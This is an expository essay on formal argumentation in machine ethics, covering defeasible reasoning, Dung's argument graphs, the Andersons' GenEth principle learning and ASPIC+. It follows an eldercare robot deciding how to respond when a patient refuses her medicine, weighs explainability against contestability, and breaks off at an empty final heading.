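# Formal argumentation in machine ethics: can a robot's moral decisions be explained and contested?

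## What is defeasible reasoning, and why would a robot need it for moral decisions?

Formal argumentation is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence. It represents reasoning as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and gives exact rules for which arguments a reasoner may accept. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. Some researchers combine the two, proposing that a robot should build arguments for and against the actions open to it, work out which arguments survive attack, and act on those that do. A person could then look at the robot's reasons, object to them, and get the decision changed.

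Suppose a robot is helping an elderly woman at home, and her doctor has prescribed a blood pressure tablet for eight in the morning. At eight the robot concludes that it should offer her the tablet and reminds her to take it, but she refuses. Clear-minded adults like her may refuse treatment, so the robot should now drop the matter. Then she adds that last week's sleeping pill made her dizzy and she won't take another. She was refusing a different medicine, so the robot again has good reason to offer her the tablet and to tell her what it is.

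The conclusion was withdrawn and then restored, yet every premise stayed true: the doctor did order the tablet, it was eight o'clock, and she did refuse. Reasoning is called defeasible when new information can force a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion without showing that any premise was false.

Such cases already arise with robots in people's homes. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes ElliQ, a lamp-shaped companion robot for older people who live alone. It keeps track of its user's medicines, and Washington State's Medicaid programme began reimbursing it in 2026. The maker's code of ethics, which two of the paper's authors helped to write, gives the user's wishes authority over all interactions. But when a user connects the robot to health professionals, the professionals set the medication instructions, so the two commitments conflict if the user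 refuses a tablet.

### Why deduction is not enough

Deductive logic cannot represent what happened at eight o'clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that deductive consequence is monotonic, meaning that if a conclusion p follows from premises Γ, it also follows from Γ together with any further premises Δ. Once a purely deductive robot concludes from the rule "if the doctor has ordered a medicine for this hour, offer it" that it should offer a medicine, nothing it learns later can remove that conclusion. Adding a second rule, "never offer a medicine to someone who has refused it", only produces a contradiction when someone has refused, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

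The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons against writing the exceptions into a law of nature, and both also apply to rules of conduct. The rule becomes hopelessly long, and there are exceptions that nobody has met yet or can imagine. A programmer who remembers to list refusal as an exception will probably not have listed a mix-up with last week's sleeping pill.

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock points out that nobody can rationally deny the conclusion of a deductive argument without also denying a premise. By contrast, if someone concludes that all swans are white after seeing many white ones, a single black swan in Australia refutes the conclusion without casting doubt on any earlier observation. Pollock calls the new information a defeater, and defeaters can themselves be defeated. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, tells us that some swans are not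 white, and then Simon, whom we trust, tells us that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has not shown that all swans are white, but he has removed the reason for giving up that belief, so the original argument stands again. The woman's remark about the sleeping pill plays the same role as Simon's remark about Herbert.

Philosophers took the word "defeasible" from H. L. A. Hart's work on law in the 1940s. AI researchers arrived at the same idea in the early 1980s without knowing the philosophical literature, and named it nonmonotonic logic. Pollock criticizes the philosophers for looking only casually at the logical structure of defeasible reasoning, and calls the AI researchers "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve".

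### Duties that can give way

In moral philosophy the idea goes back at least to W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then finding that he could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He thinks he should break it. Kant, on Ross's reading, allows no such exception. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall allow it because they recognize only one duty, to produce as much good as possible, and preventing the accident produces more.

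Ross rejects this explanation too. Suppose that keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal amounts of good. Ross would not hesitate to keep the promise, so the promise must count for something apart from its results. He calls this a prima facie duty, which is a duty that holds unless another duty outweighs it in the case at hand. His list covers keeping promises, repairing wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring others, and he holds the last to be more binding than doing good. Ross himself complained that the Latin phrase is misleading. A prima facie duty is a real consideration for or against an act, even when another duty outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) stresses that it is not a mere appearance that closer inspection might dispel.

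This makes moral reasoning defeasible. Having made a promise is a good reason to conclude that one ought to keep it, but one withdraws that conclusion on learning of the accident. The promise is still a reason to act, though it no longer settles what one ought to do.

Ross did not claim that his list was complete, and it is incomplete for a care robot because it contains no separate duty to respect a patient's refusal. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an eldercare robot with seven duties, which include respecting the patient's autonomy, preventing harm to her and doing her good. The robot can remind her, warn her that it will notify an overseer, and then do so.

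A harder problem is that Ross offers no formula for deciding which duty is weightier. He says one must study the situation until one forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)". He replies to critics who say this gives no guidance that his rivals are no better off, since anyone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure must also rely on opinion. That seems a fair reply to Moore, but it does not help someone programming a robot, who has to build the comparison into the machine in some form before the woman refuses her tablet.

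### What machine ethics asks of a robot

Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, describes machine ethics as a search for behavioural constraints that are formal, unambiguous and possible to implement. James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, sorts machines by how much moral reasoning they do themselves. Any machine whose actions help or harm people is an ethical-impact agent, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or honesty built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right sum or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a situation and resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality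 and free will.

A pill dispenser that locks after one dose is an implicit agent. A robot that weighs a patient's refusal against the risk of a missed dose is an explicit agent, or close to one, since Moor grants that the difference is sometimes a matter of degree. He recommends aiming for explicit agents, because full agents are too ambitious a goal and implicit agents are not ambitious enough. People disagree about the right answer in moral cases, so he thinks comparing a robot's verdicts with human ones will convince few people. He suggests that asking the robot to justify its decision and assessing that justification gives better evidence of competence, which means a robot that cannot give reasons is hard to evaluate.

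Instead of reasoning with arguments, a robot could give each outcome a number and choose the action with the highest expected total. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) challenge this approach in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*. In their example, a hospital robot has enough charge to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to get back to its charging station afterwards. Other patients will probably need resuscitation later, and with suitable figures the calculation favours leaving to recharge. At least some ethicists would say that the robot must stay, and people who watched it leave would not trust it again.

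Baum and colleagues conclude that designers should state moral principles explicitly and use formal argumentation both to make decisions and to explain them. Their case is less decisive than it looks, because a consequentialist can include the loss of trust when adding up utilities, and the paper concedes that adjusting the numbers might be enough for a full moral agent. Its stronger point is that people want to know in advance what a robot will never do, and they can't learn this from a table of utilities.

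### Arguments that attack each other

The standard way to compute which arguments survive comes from Phan Minh Dung's 1995 paper *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung ignores the content of arguments and defines an argument graph, or abstract argumentation framework, as a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. The framework does not specify where the attacks come from. Methods that build arguments and attacks from rules and premises are called structured argumentation, and the eldercare robot of Liao and colleagues uses one of them.

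The definitions build on one another:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. (Dung's word for a defended argument is "acceptable".)
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that one cannot enlarge without losing admissibility.
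- The grounded extension is the result of a cautious procedure. Start with the empty set, collect every argument it defends, then every argument that this new set defends, and stop when nothing changes.

An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together under a stated rule, called a semantics. If F(S) is the set of arguments that a set S defends, the grounded extension is the smallest S for which F(S) = S. Dung proves that every argument graph has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension.

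The morning's events can be drawn as a graph of three arguments. Argument A is that the robot should offer the tablet, because the doctor ordered it for this hour. Argument B is that the robot should drop the matter, because she has refused. Argument C is that her refusal does not apply, because she was thinking of another pill. B attacks A, and C attacks B.

The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers. C is the only such argument, so F(∅) = {C}. {C} defends A because C attacks B, A's only attacker. {C} does not defend B, because C attacks B and nothing attacks C. So F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again gives the same set, so the procedure stops.

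The preferred extension can be found by checking the eight possible sets of arguments. Five are conflict-free: the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}. {A} is not admissible because it does not counter the attack from B, and {B} is not admissible because it does not counter the attack from C. The largest admissible set is {A, C}, which is also the grounded extension. The preferred and grounded extensions are always the same when a finite graph contains no cycle of attacks.

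Running the calculation at each stage of the morning shows the defeasible pattern:

| Arguments known | Attacks | Grounded extension | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | {A} | offer the tablet |
| A, B | B attacks A | {B} | drop the matter |
| A, B, C | B attacks A, C attacks B | {A, C} | offer the tablet |

Nobody deleted anything between the rows. The robot only learned more.

But suppose she hears what the tablet is and still says no. Argument D is that the robot should notify a nurse, because a missed dose could harm her. Argument E is that it should notify nobody, because the decision is hers. Each argument attacks the other, so the empty set defends neither, F(∅) = ∅, and the grounded extension is empty. The sets {D} and {E} are both admissible, since each argument attacks its own attacker, but {D, E} contains a conflict. There are therefore two preferred extensions, {D} and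 {E}, and they recommend opposite actions. In these systems, a moral dilemma is a case where acceptable extensions contain incompatible obligations.

Dung illustrates the same graph with Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican and so presumably not. Pollock says we should withhold belief when arguments are deadlocked like this, as we would if one reliable witness reported rain and another reported none. That works for beliefs about the weather, but a care robot cannot withhold action in the same way, because if it does nothing, it has notified nobody and has in effect sided with E.

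Further information may break the tie. Let G be the argument that one missed dose of this drug does no harm, as her doctor has noted. G attacks D, and nothing attacks G, so F(∅) = {G} and F({G}) = {E, G}. The robot therefore leaves the nurse alone. Without such a fact, only a judgement that one duty outweighs the other can break the tie. The graph cannot produce that judgement, and neither could Ross's theory.

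### Inspecting, challenging, revising

Say the robot's designers have ranked preventing harm above respecting autonomy, and the robot notifies the nurse. The woman may want to inspect the decision, that is, to find out why the robot made it. She may also want to challenge it by putting an objection to someone or something obliged to consider it, and she may want it revised.

A decision is explainable when the system can give a person its reasons in a form she can follow. The explanation is also faithful if those reasons produced the decision, rather than being a plausible story told afterwards. A decision is contestable when the person can object to it and a sound objection changes the outcome. Similarly, for AI in public administration, *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) ties explainability to information about a system's logic, parameters and purposes, and contestability to practical powers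 such as controlling the input data, requesting revision and auditing. It adds that design and policy texts generally treat explainability as the means to contestability.

A decision can be fully explainable without being contestable. Suppose the robot shows her arguments D and E and the ranking that favoured D. The explanation is faithful and she understands it, but she replies that her doctor cancelled this tablet on Tuesday. If the robot cannot take in that argument and recompute, and nobody else has the authority to overrule it, she cannot contest the decision. An "I disagree" button that sent her complaint to an unread file would let her challenge it in name only.

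Explanations may also leave out what a person needs to contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) examines machine-learning systems that decide on loans, hiring and suspected cheating. It finds that standard explanations, including counterfactual ones (which tell a person what would have had to differ for the outcome to change), reveal errors only in cases similar to the person's own. An applicant may learn that the model treats someone very like her wrongly, but that does not give her sufficient grounds for overturning the decision about herself. The finding concerns opaque classifiers and may not extend to argument graphs, which can show the reasons the system used.

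Contesting a decision does not always require an explanation, either. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that a measure of the model's uncertainty does not explain a decision but can still help someone argue that it should be overturned. According to the paper, contestability also depends partly on background conditions such as legal guardrails, which better software cannot provide. In the woman's case, a house rule that requires a nurse to hear her side and allows the nurse to overrule the robot might help more than any graph, because the woman could then contest the decision without learning how the robot reached it.

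The paper also treats contesting as a way to change a decision already made. This is straightforward for a refused loan, because the bank can still grant it. But the robot's decision took effect when the nurse's phone rang, so a successful objection can at most change what the nurse does next and what the robot does tomorrow at eight.

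## How does an argument graph choose what a care robot does?

The blood pressure tablet example started with a given set of arguments and a ranking that put preventing harm above autonomy. A working robot needs a source for both. The computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the engineer Vincent Berenz designed an eldercare robot that computes its moral preferences. Their paper *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes a simulated and a physical version.

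The Andersons' robot scored its possible actions, sorted them from best to worst and carried out the first, without using arguments. Liao and colleagues, who include both Andersons, acknowledge that this version could not explain its choices, and they recast its decision procedure as an argument graph. Their main example resembles the scene at eight o'clock. A medicine is due, the robot has reminded the patient, and she has refused.

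### Scoring the actions

The robot first represents its situation as ten yes-or-no perceptions. Two record whether its battery is low and whether it is full. Three concern the medicine, and record whether a reminder is due, whether the robot has given it, and whether the patient has refused. The other five record whether she has kept still for too long, whether the robot has engaged her, whether interaction is lacking, whether the robot has warned her, and whether she has ignored the warning. The robot's six possible actions are to charge its battery, remind the patient, engage her if she has not moved for some time, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a position where it looks for tasks.

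A decision tree, a branching series of questions about the perceptions, then scores every action on seven duties. A score of 2 means the action strongly satisfies the duty, 1 means it somewhat satisfies it, and 0 means it neither satisfies nor violates it. A score of −1 means the action somewhat violates the duty, and −2 means it strongly violates it. A learning program derived the tree from example situations and their correct scores, which the project's ethicist supplied.

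For the refused medicine, with the battery full, the tree gives these scores (an empty cell means 0):

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimize harm | Do good | Avoid non-interaction | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charge | | 1 | −1 | −1 | | | |
| remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | | | |
| engage | | −1 | −1 | −1 | | | |
| warn | | | 1 | −1 | | −1 | |
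| notify | | | 1 | −1 | | −2 | |
| seek task | | −1 | −1 | 1 | | | |

An earlier prototype took some of its moral input directly from a person. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a Nao, a small humanoid robot, whose overseer entered when each medicine was due, the most harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable), and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The overseer also entered how much good the medicine could do and how soon that good would be lost. The program used these entries to raise or lower the scores as time passed.

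### Learning a principle from ethicists

No action in the table is best on every duty, so the robot needs a rule for comparing actions. The Andersons call this rule a principle and learn it with a program called GenEth, introduced in Anderson and Anderson (2014). GenEth is based on Ross's moral theory, which has no formula for weighing duties. But the Andersons note that the theory's defenders think it is obvious in particular cases which duty should prevail. GenEth collects verdicts on such cases and generalizes from them.

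To compare two actions, the program subtracts the second action's score on each duty from the first's. A principle is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference for every duty. The first action is preferable if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

A driving example shows how GenEth finds the minimums. The question is whether an automatic system should take control from the driver, and the duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist judges that the system should leave the driver in control. Subtracting the scores for taking control from the scores for leaving the driver in control gives (0, 0, 2). Reversing the subtraction gives (0, 0, −2), which the principle must reject.

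GenEth begins with the clause (−2, −2, −2), which accepts everything because no difference can be lower than −2. Raising the last number to −1 is enough to exclude the reversed case, which gives (−2, −2, −1). In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the verdict is to take over, with a difference of (0, 2, −2). The existing clause wrongly rejects this difference and wrongly accepts its reverse, (0, −2, 2). GenEth tightens the first clause to (−2, −1, −1) and adds a second, (−2, 1, −2), under which an action wins if it is at least one point better at staying in lane. This continues until the principle accepts every verdict entered so far and rejects every reversed one.

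If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must add a duty that separates them or widen the scale. Anderson and Anderson prefer this method to giving each duty a fixed weight, because they proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact.

In a test of GenEth, five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth used a separately learned principle for each domain. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's. A majority gave the same answer as GenEth on every question, and all five did on 17 of the 28.

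The figure somewhat overstates how well the program did. About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The most contested topic was whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept her decision about treatment. Anderson and Anderson consider this a sensitive area where people are less likely to deploy a machine, but a robot that responds to a refusal with a warning already works in that area. The test also predates the eldercare robot's own principle, so it supports that principle only indirectly.

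### Why warning beats charging

The eldercare robot's principle has ten clauses, with the duties in the same order as before:

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| u2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
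| u5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

To find out whether the robot should warn the patient or charge its battery, subtract one row of scores from the other:

- warn: (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, −1, 0)
- charge: (0, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0)
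- warn minus charge: (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0)
- minimums in u7: (−1, −4, 1, −2, −4, −4, 0)

Every difference reaches its minimum, so warning is preferable to charging. The reverse subtraction gives (0, 1, −2, 0, 0, 1, 0), which meets none of the ten clauses. Warning is also preferable to notifying (through u5), seeking a task (through u7) and the two remaining actions, so it comes first on the list.

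Under clause u7, an action that is one point better at minimizing harm wins however much worse it is for the patient's autonomy, provided it does not lose too much on commitments, good or immobility. The clause sets a minimum of −4 for autonomy, which excludes nothing because two scores between −2 and 2 cannot differ by more than 4. Her autonomy counts only in the choice between warning and notifying, where it favours warning, the milder action. If the robot could not warn her, it would notify the overseer. Clause u7 breaks the tie over calling the nurse, which a bare argument graph could not do.

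The robot makes a different decision before she refuses. Slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, include a table that fits the moment when a reminder is due. Reminding scores 1 for honouring commitments, and every other action scores −1. Subtracting the scores for charging from those for reminding gives (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies clause u8. Reminding beats the other four actions through the same clause.

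So the robot withdraws its decision to remind her once she has refused, as defeasible reasoning requires. Her refusal became an argument in the three-argument graph at eight o'clock, but here it switches one perception from no to yes, and the decision tree produces a new table. The withdrawal happens before anyone has built an argument. None of the ten perceptions could record that she was thinking of last week's sleeping pill.

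### From scores to arguments

Liao and colleagues turn these comparisons into a graph using assumption-based argumentation, a kind of structured argumentation. It needs a set of rules, a set of assumptions, and a contrary for each assumption, which is the statement that counts against it. An argument is a chain of rules leading from some assumptions to a claim. One argument attacks another when its claim is the contrary of an assumption the other uses, so an argument that uses no assumptions has no attackers.

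*A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* (Toni, 2014) gives the example of a walker whose friend offers them lasagna. Assuming the walker eats it, and given that it is good food, the walker will be happy. But assuming there is no fork and the walker's hands are dirty, the walker should not eat it. "Not eating" is the contrary of "eating", so the second argument attacks the first. Finding a fork would defeat the second argument, because "fork" is the contrary of "no fork".

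For the robot, each assumption is that the scores of a particular action are acceptable, and its contrary is that they are not. There are two kinds of rule:

- An action rule leads from "the scores of warn are acceptable" to "warn". Only an action that satisfies at least one duty gets such a rule, so remind and engage drop out.
- A principle rule leads from "the scores of warn are acceptable", together with clause u7, to "the scores of charge are not acceptable". There is one for each pair of remaining actions in which the first beats the second.

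The four action rules and six principle rules yield ten arguments:

| Argument | Assumes acceptable scores for | Claim | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | charge | charge | X5, X6, X7 |
| X2 | warn | warn | none |
| X3 | notify | notify | X8 |
| X4 | seek task | seek task | X9, X10 |
| X5 | warn (with u7) | charge's scores are not acceptable | none |
| X6 | notify (with u7) | charge's scores are not acceptable | X8 |
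| X7 | seek task (with u4) | charge's scores are not acceptable | X9, X10 |
| X8 | warn (with u5) | notify's scores are not acceptable | none |
| X9 | warn (with u7) | seek task's scores are not acceptable | none |
| X10 | notify (with u7) | seek task's scores are not acceptable | X8 |

Four arguments have no attackers, so F(∅) = {X2, X5, X8, X9}. Each of the other six has an attacker in this set, so the grounded extension contains only these four. The graph has no cycle of attacks, so this is also the only preferred extension. X2 is the only argument in it whose claim is an action, so the robot warns the patient.

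### The two explanations

Liao and colleagues take their explanations from the graph. The robot accepts "warn" because X2 is in the only extension, and X2 is there because nothing attacks its assumption. They say this means, in moral terms, that one point of harm prevention overrides one point of violated autonomy and one point of good left undone.

The robot rejects "charge" because X5 attacks X1 and the robot accepts both premises of X5, namely clause u7 and the scores for warning. In terms of duties, reducing harm is preferable to staying ready for work, even with some loss of autonomy. The explanation leaves out the duty to do good because the two actions score the same on it.

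The second explanation is more informative because it includes the rival action and the clause that decided between them, while the first shows only that no rival won. "Overrides" compares an action with an alternative, but the row of scores for warning doesn't include one.

A decision can also have more than one true explanation. Warning beats notifying by (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The paper attributes this to clause u5, under which an action wins if it is no worse on any duty except readiness, where it may be worse by at most one point. But the difference also meets u3, under which an action wins if it shows more respect for autonomy and stays within limits on what it gives up on other duties. A patient would probably find u3 the better answer to "Why did you warn me instead of calling someone?" Similarly, warning beats charging through u10 as well as u7. Adding these clauses to the graph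 would add arguments without changing the decision.

### When the battery readings conflict

So far the robot has treated its perceptions as correct. Liao and colleagues add a second graph for cases where those perceptions conflict. In their example, the sensors report that the battery is low, that it is full and that it is abnormal. The assumptions are "low", "full" and "not abnormal". There are three rules: if the battery is low, it is not full; if it is full and not abnormal, it is not low; and, unconditionally, it is abnormal.

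This gives six arguments. Y1, Y2 and Y3 are the assumptions "full", "low" and "not abnormal". Y4 is the inference from "low" to "not full", and attacks Y1 and Y5. Y5 is the inference from "full" and "not abnormal" to "not low", and attacks Y2 and Y4. Y6 is the fact that the battery is abnormal, and attacks Y3 and Y5.

Only Y6 has no attackers, so F(∅) = {Y6}. Y6 defends Y2 and Y4 by attacking Y5, their only attacker. So F({Y6}) = {Y2, Y4, Y6}, and applying F again adds nothing. The robot concludes that its battery is low, not full, and abnormal. The paper describes this graph as free of cycles, although Y4 and Y5 attack each other. This error doesn't change the result, because Y6 defeats Y5 anyway.

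Without the report of an abnormal battery, the method would have no justified situation to score. Y4 and Y5 would still attack each other, and one preferred extension would contain "low" and another "full". The paper's definition of a justified situation requires the robot to accept or reject every assumption outright.

In the example, the robot settles the matter, and the decision tree makes a new table from the corrected perceptions. Charging now scores 2 for readiness, and remind and engage fall to −2. Nothing else changes, and warning still wins. According to the paper, the principle rules also stay the same, but its numbers produce one more. Charging minus seeking a task is now (0, 3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), which exactly meets u9. Seeking a task also still beats charging under u4, so the robot would face a tie if these were its only two options.

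### What the graph adds to the robot

Liao and colleagues prove that the graph selects the same actions as the original procedure. An action can come first in the procedure's sorting if and only if at least one extension contains the argument for that action. If only one action can come first, there is only one extension. Someone who trusted the original robot's choices therefore has the same reason to trust the graph's.

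The proof assumes that an action satisfying no duty is less preferable, so the graph contains no argument for such an action. This assumption can fail. If the robot could only charge or stand still, and standing still scored 0 on everything, standing still minus charging would be (0, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). That meets u7, so the original procedure would have the robot stand still, but the graph would contain an argument for charging and nothing against it. In the published example, warning satisfies a duty, so this problem does not arise.

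The ten clauses also leave some conflicts between doing good and respecting autonomy unresolved. If one action is two points better than another for the patient's good and one point worse for her autonomy, with everything else equal, the difference is (0, 0, 0, 2, 0, −1, 0). Neither this difference nor its reverse meets any of the clauses. If each action satisfies some duty and the robot has no other options, neither action's argument attacks the other, so both enter the same extension. The graph then recommends two incompatible actions and shows no conflict between them. The Andersons hold that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree, but here the robot would have no sign that it had reached such a case.

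The graph reproduces the sorting procedure, so it adds no moral reasoning. An attack means that one row of scores beats another under some clause. Defence, the central idea in Dung's theory, plays no part in the choice to warn. All four accepted arguments are accepted because they have no attackers, and the proof for cases with a single best action relies on the same fact. The battery graph makes more use of argumentation, since a fact about the battery defends one reading against another.

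The graph makes the procedure easier to inspect, but only in part. Liao and colleagues list four kinds of knowledge that the original robot left implicit: how the tree gets from perceptions to scores, the scores themselves, the clauses, and the cases behind the clauses. Their graph displays only the scores and the clauses. It does not show why charging a full battery scores 1 for readiness, or why looking for another task does the patient more good than warning her about her medicine. A person who thinks a score or a clause is wrong also cannot argue against it in the graph. They say at one point that both scores and clauses are open to attack, but for simplicity they make only the scores into assumptions, and only the scores of a rival action can attack these.

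The paper acknowledges that the cases are missing and leaves linking the principle to its source cases for future work. GenEth already records such links. Anderson and Anderson show a display connecting each driving case to the clause it satisfies, and they suggest that a robot could cite those cases to justify its actions. For now, a patient who asks why a small reduction in harm counts for more than her refusal can learn that u7 determined this, but not which cases the ethicists were judging when GenEth learned u7.

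## What do attack and defence stand for in a moral disagreement?

In the eldercare robot's graph, every attack meant that one action's row of scores ranked above another's. People can disagree about a robot's conduct in other ways. The woman with the blood pressure tablet might say her doctor has cancelled it. Her daughter might say a shake of the head from someone half asleep is not a refusal. A nurse might grant both points and still think preventing a stroke matters more. Each objection needs a different answer, so it helps to know which part of an argument an attack targets.

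### Where an attack can land

Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. Suppose a vase looks red, and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The look of the vase is no longer evidence of its colour, but the vase may still be red, since red vases look red under red light too.

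ASPIC+, a widely used framework for structured argumentation, adds attacks on premises. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024), set out its definitions. Arguments start from axioms, which nobody can attack, or from ordinary premises, which people can. Strict rules (written →) guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules (written ⇒) only support them. One argument can attack another in three ways:

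- It undermines the other argument if its conclusion contradicts one of that argument's ordinary premises.
- It undercuts the other argument if its conclusion is that a defeasible rule used there does not apply.
- It rebuts the other argument if its conclusion contradicts something that the other derived by a defeasible rule.

The scene at eight o'clock needs two rules:

- r1: the doctor ordered the tablet ⇒ offer it
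- r2: she refused ⇒ do not offer it

If the doctor cancelled the tablet on Tuesday, that undermines the argument built on r1. The woman's remark about last week's sleeping pill undercuts r2. She did refuse, and a mix-up is not itself a reason to offer a tablet, but her refusal no longer supports leaving her alone. The arguments built on r1 and r2 rebut each other, because one duty favours offering the tablet and another opposes it.

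That last attack runs both ways, whereas in the three-argument graph of the same scene, the refusal attacked the prescription but not the reverse. ASPIC+ gives a one-way attack only if someone ranks r2 above r1, or makes a refusal an exception that switches r1 off. So the one-way attack in the earlier graph already contained the moral judgement that a clear refusal overrides a doctor's order.

Designers can also put a rule beyond dispute by making it strict, which means that nobody can rebut its conclusion directly. If "never give a medicine to someone who refuses it" is strict, an opponent has to attack an earlier step, for example by denying that the patient refused. This is a natural way to express an absolute prohibition, but a person who thinks the prohibition is wrong has no way to attack it.

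### "Counts as" and "may"

Some disputes are about categories. Everyone may agree that the woman shook her head but disagree about whether that counts as refusing. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, represent such categories with constitutive norms, which derive institutional facts from plain ones, such as the rule that a bicycle counts as a vehicle. Regulative norms then attach duties to the institutional facts. In their example, the maker of a smart speaker counts as a business in Norway because it is registered there, and businesses in Norway must comply with the GDPR, Europe's data protection law.

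In ASPIC+, a constitutive norm can be a defeasible rule in the middle of an argument. Suppose the robot reasons that a missed dose counts as harm, and that it must report harm to the nurse. The woman can rebut the first step by arguing that one missed dose of this drug harms nobody. Or she can undercut it by pointing out that the clinic wrote that definition of harm for heart-failure patients, and she isn't one. Either objection removes the robot's reason for calling the nurse, even though she accepts the duty to report harm.

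Consent can be disputed in the same way. If the mother nods when the robot holds out the tablet, the robot may treat the nod as consent. Her daughter may object that her mother nods at everything before breakfast, so the nod doesn't show that she agreed.

Pardo and colleagues treat a permission as an exception to a duty, so when the two conflict, the permission defeats the duty and not the reverse. If the house rules require the robot to report every missed dose but let residents skip their vitamins unreported, the robot has no duty to report a skipped vitamin. A permission to do something and a permission not to do it create no dilemma, because the agent may do either.

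Ranking permissions above duties is plausible when someone wrote the permission as an exception to that duty, but it is too strong as a general rule. A rule that permits a robot to film a woman's bedroom at night in case she falls would also override the duty not to film her undressing. When duties conflict, the moral advisor Jiminy can rank the people and institutions whose norms clash.

The kind of attack affects what could end the dispute:

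| What people dispute | Kind of attack | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| a fact | undermining | checking the record |
| whether an exception applies | undercutting | the purpose of the rule |
| whether something counts as harm or consent | rebutting or undercutting a middle step | an agreed definition |
| whether a permission lifts a duty | rebutting, with priority to the permission | the scope of the permission |
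| which duty matters more | mutual rebutting | a ranking of the duties |

### Letting the audience decide

A bare argument graph cannot resolve the case in the last row. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, offers a solution based on the work of Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher of law who held that whether an argument persuades depends on the values of its audience. For example, some people want higher taxes for the sake of equality, and others want lower taxes for the sake of enterprise. Both sides may agree about the effects of a tax and think equality and enterprise are both good, but disagree about which is more important.

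Bench-Capon extends Dung's graph by giving each argument one value, which accepting the argument promotes or defends, and each audience a ranking of the values. An argument X defeats an argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's. One deletes the attacks that fail and computes the extensions as before.

An audience's ranking of values breaks the tie over whether the robot should call the nurse. The argument for calling her promotes preventing harm, and the argument against promotes autonomy. If the audience ranks preventing harm first, only the attack on the argument against calling succeeds, so the robot calls. If it ranks autonomy first, only the attack on the argument for calling succeeds, so the robot doesn't call.

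More generally, an audience that ranks all the values gets exactly one preferred extension if every cycle of attacks includes arguments with at least two different values. This is because somewhere in each cycle, an argument with the cycle's lowest-ranked value attacks an argument with a higher-ranked one. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle.

The proviso excludes some real dilemmas. If two residents fall at the same moment and there is only one robot, the arguments for helping each of them promote the same value, so ranking values cannot decide between them. Bench-Capon regards a cycle of practical arguments that all promote the same value as a sign of flawed reasoning. That seems too harsh here, since nobody has reasoned badly about the two residents.

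### Hal and Carla

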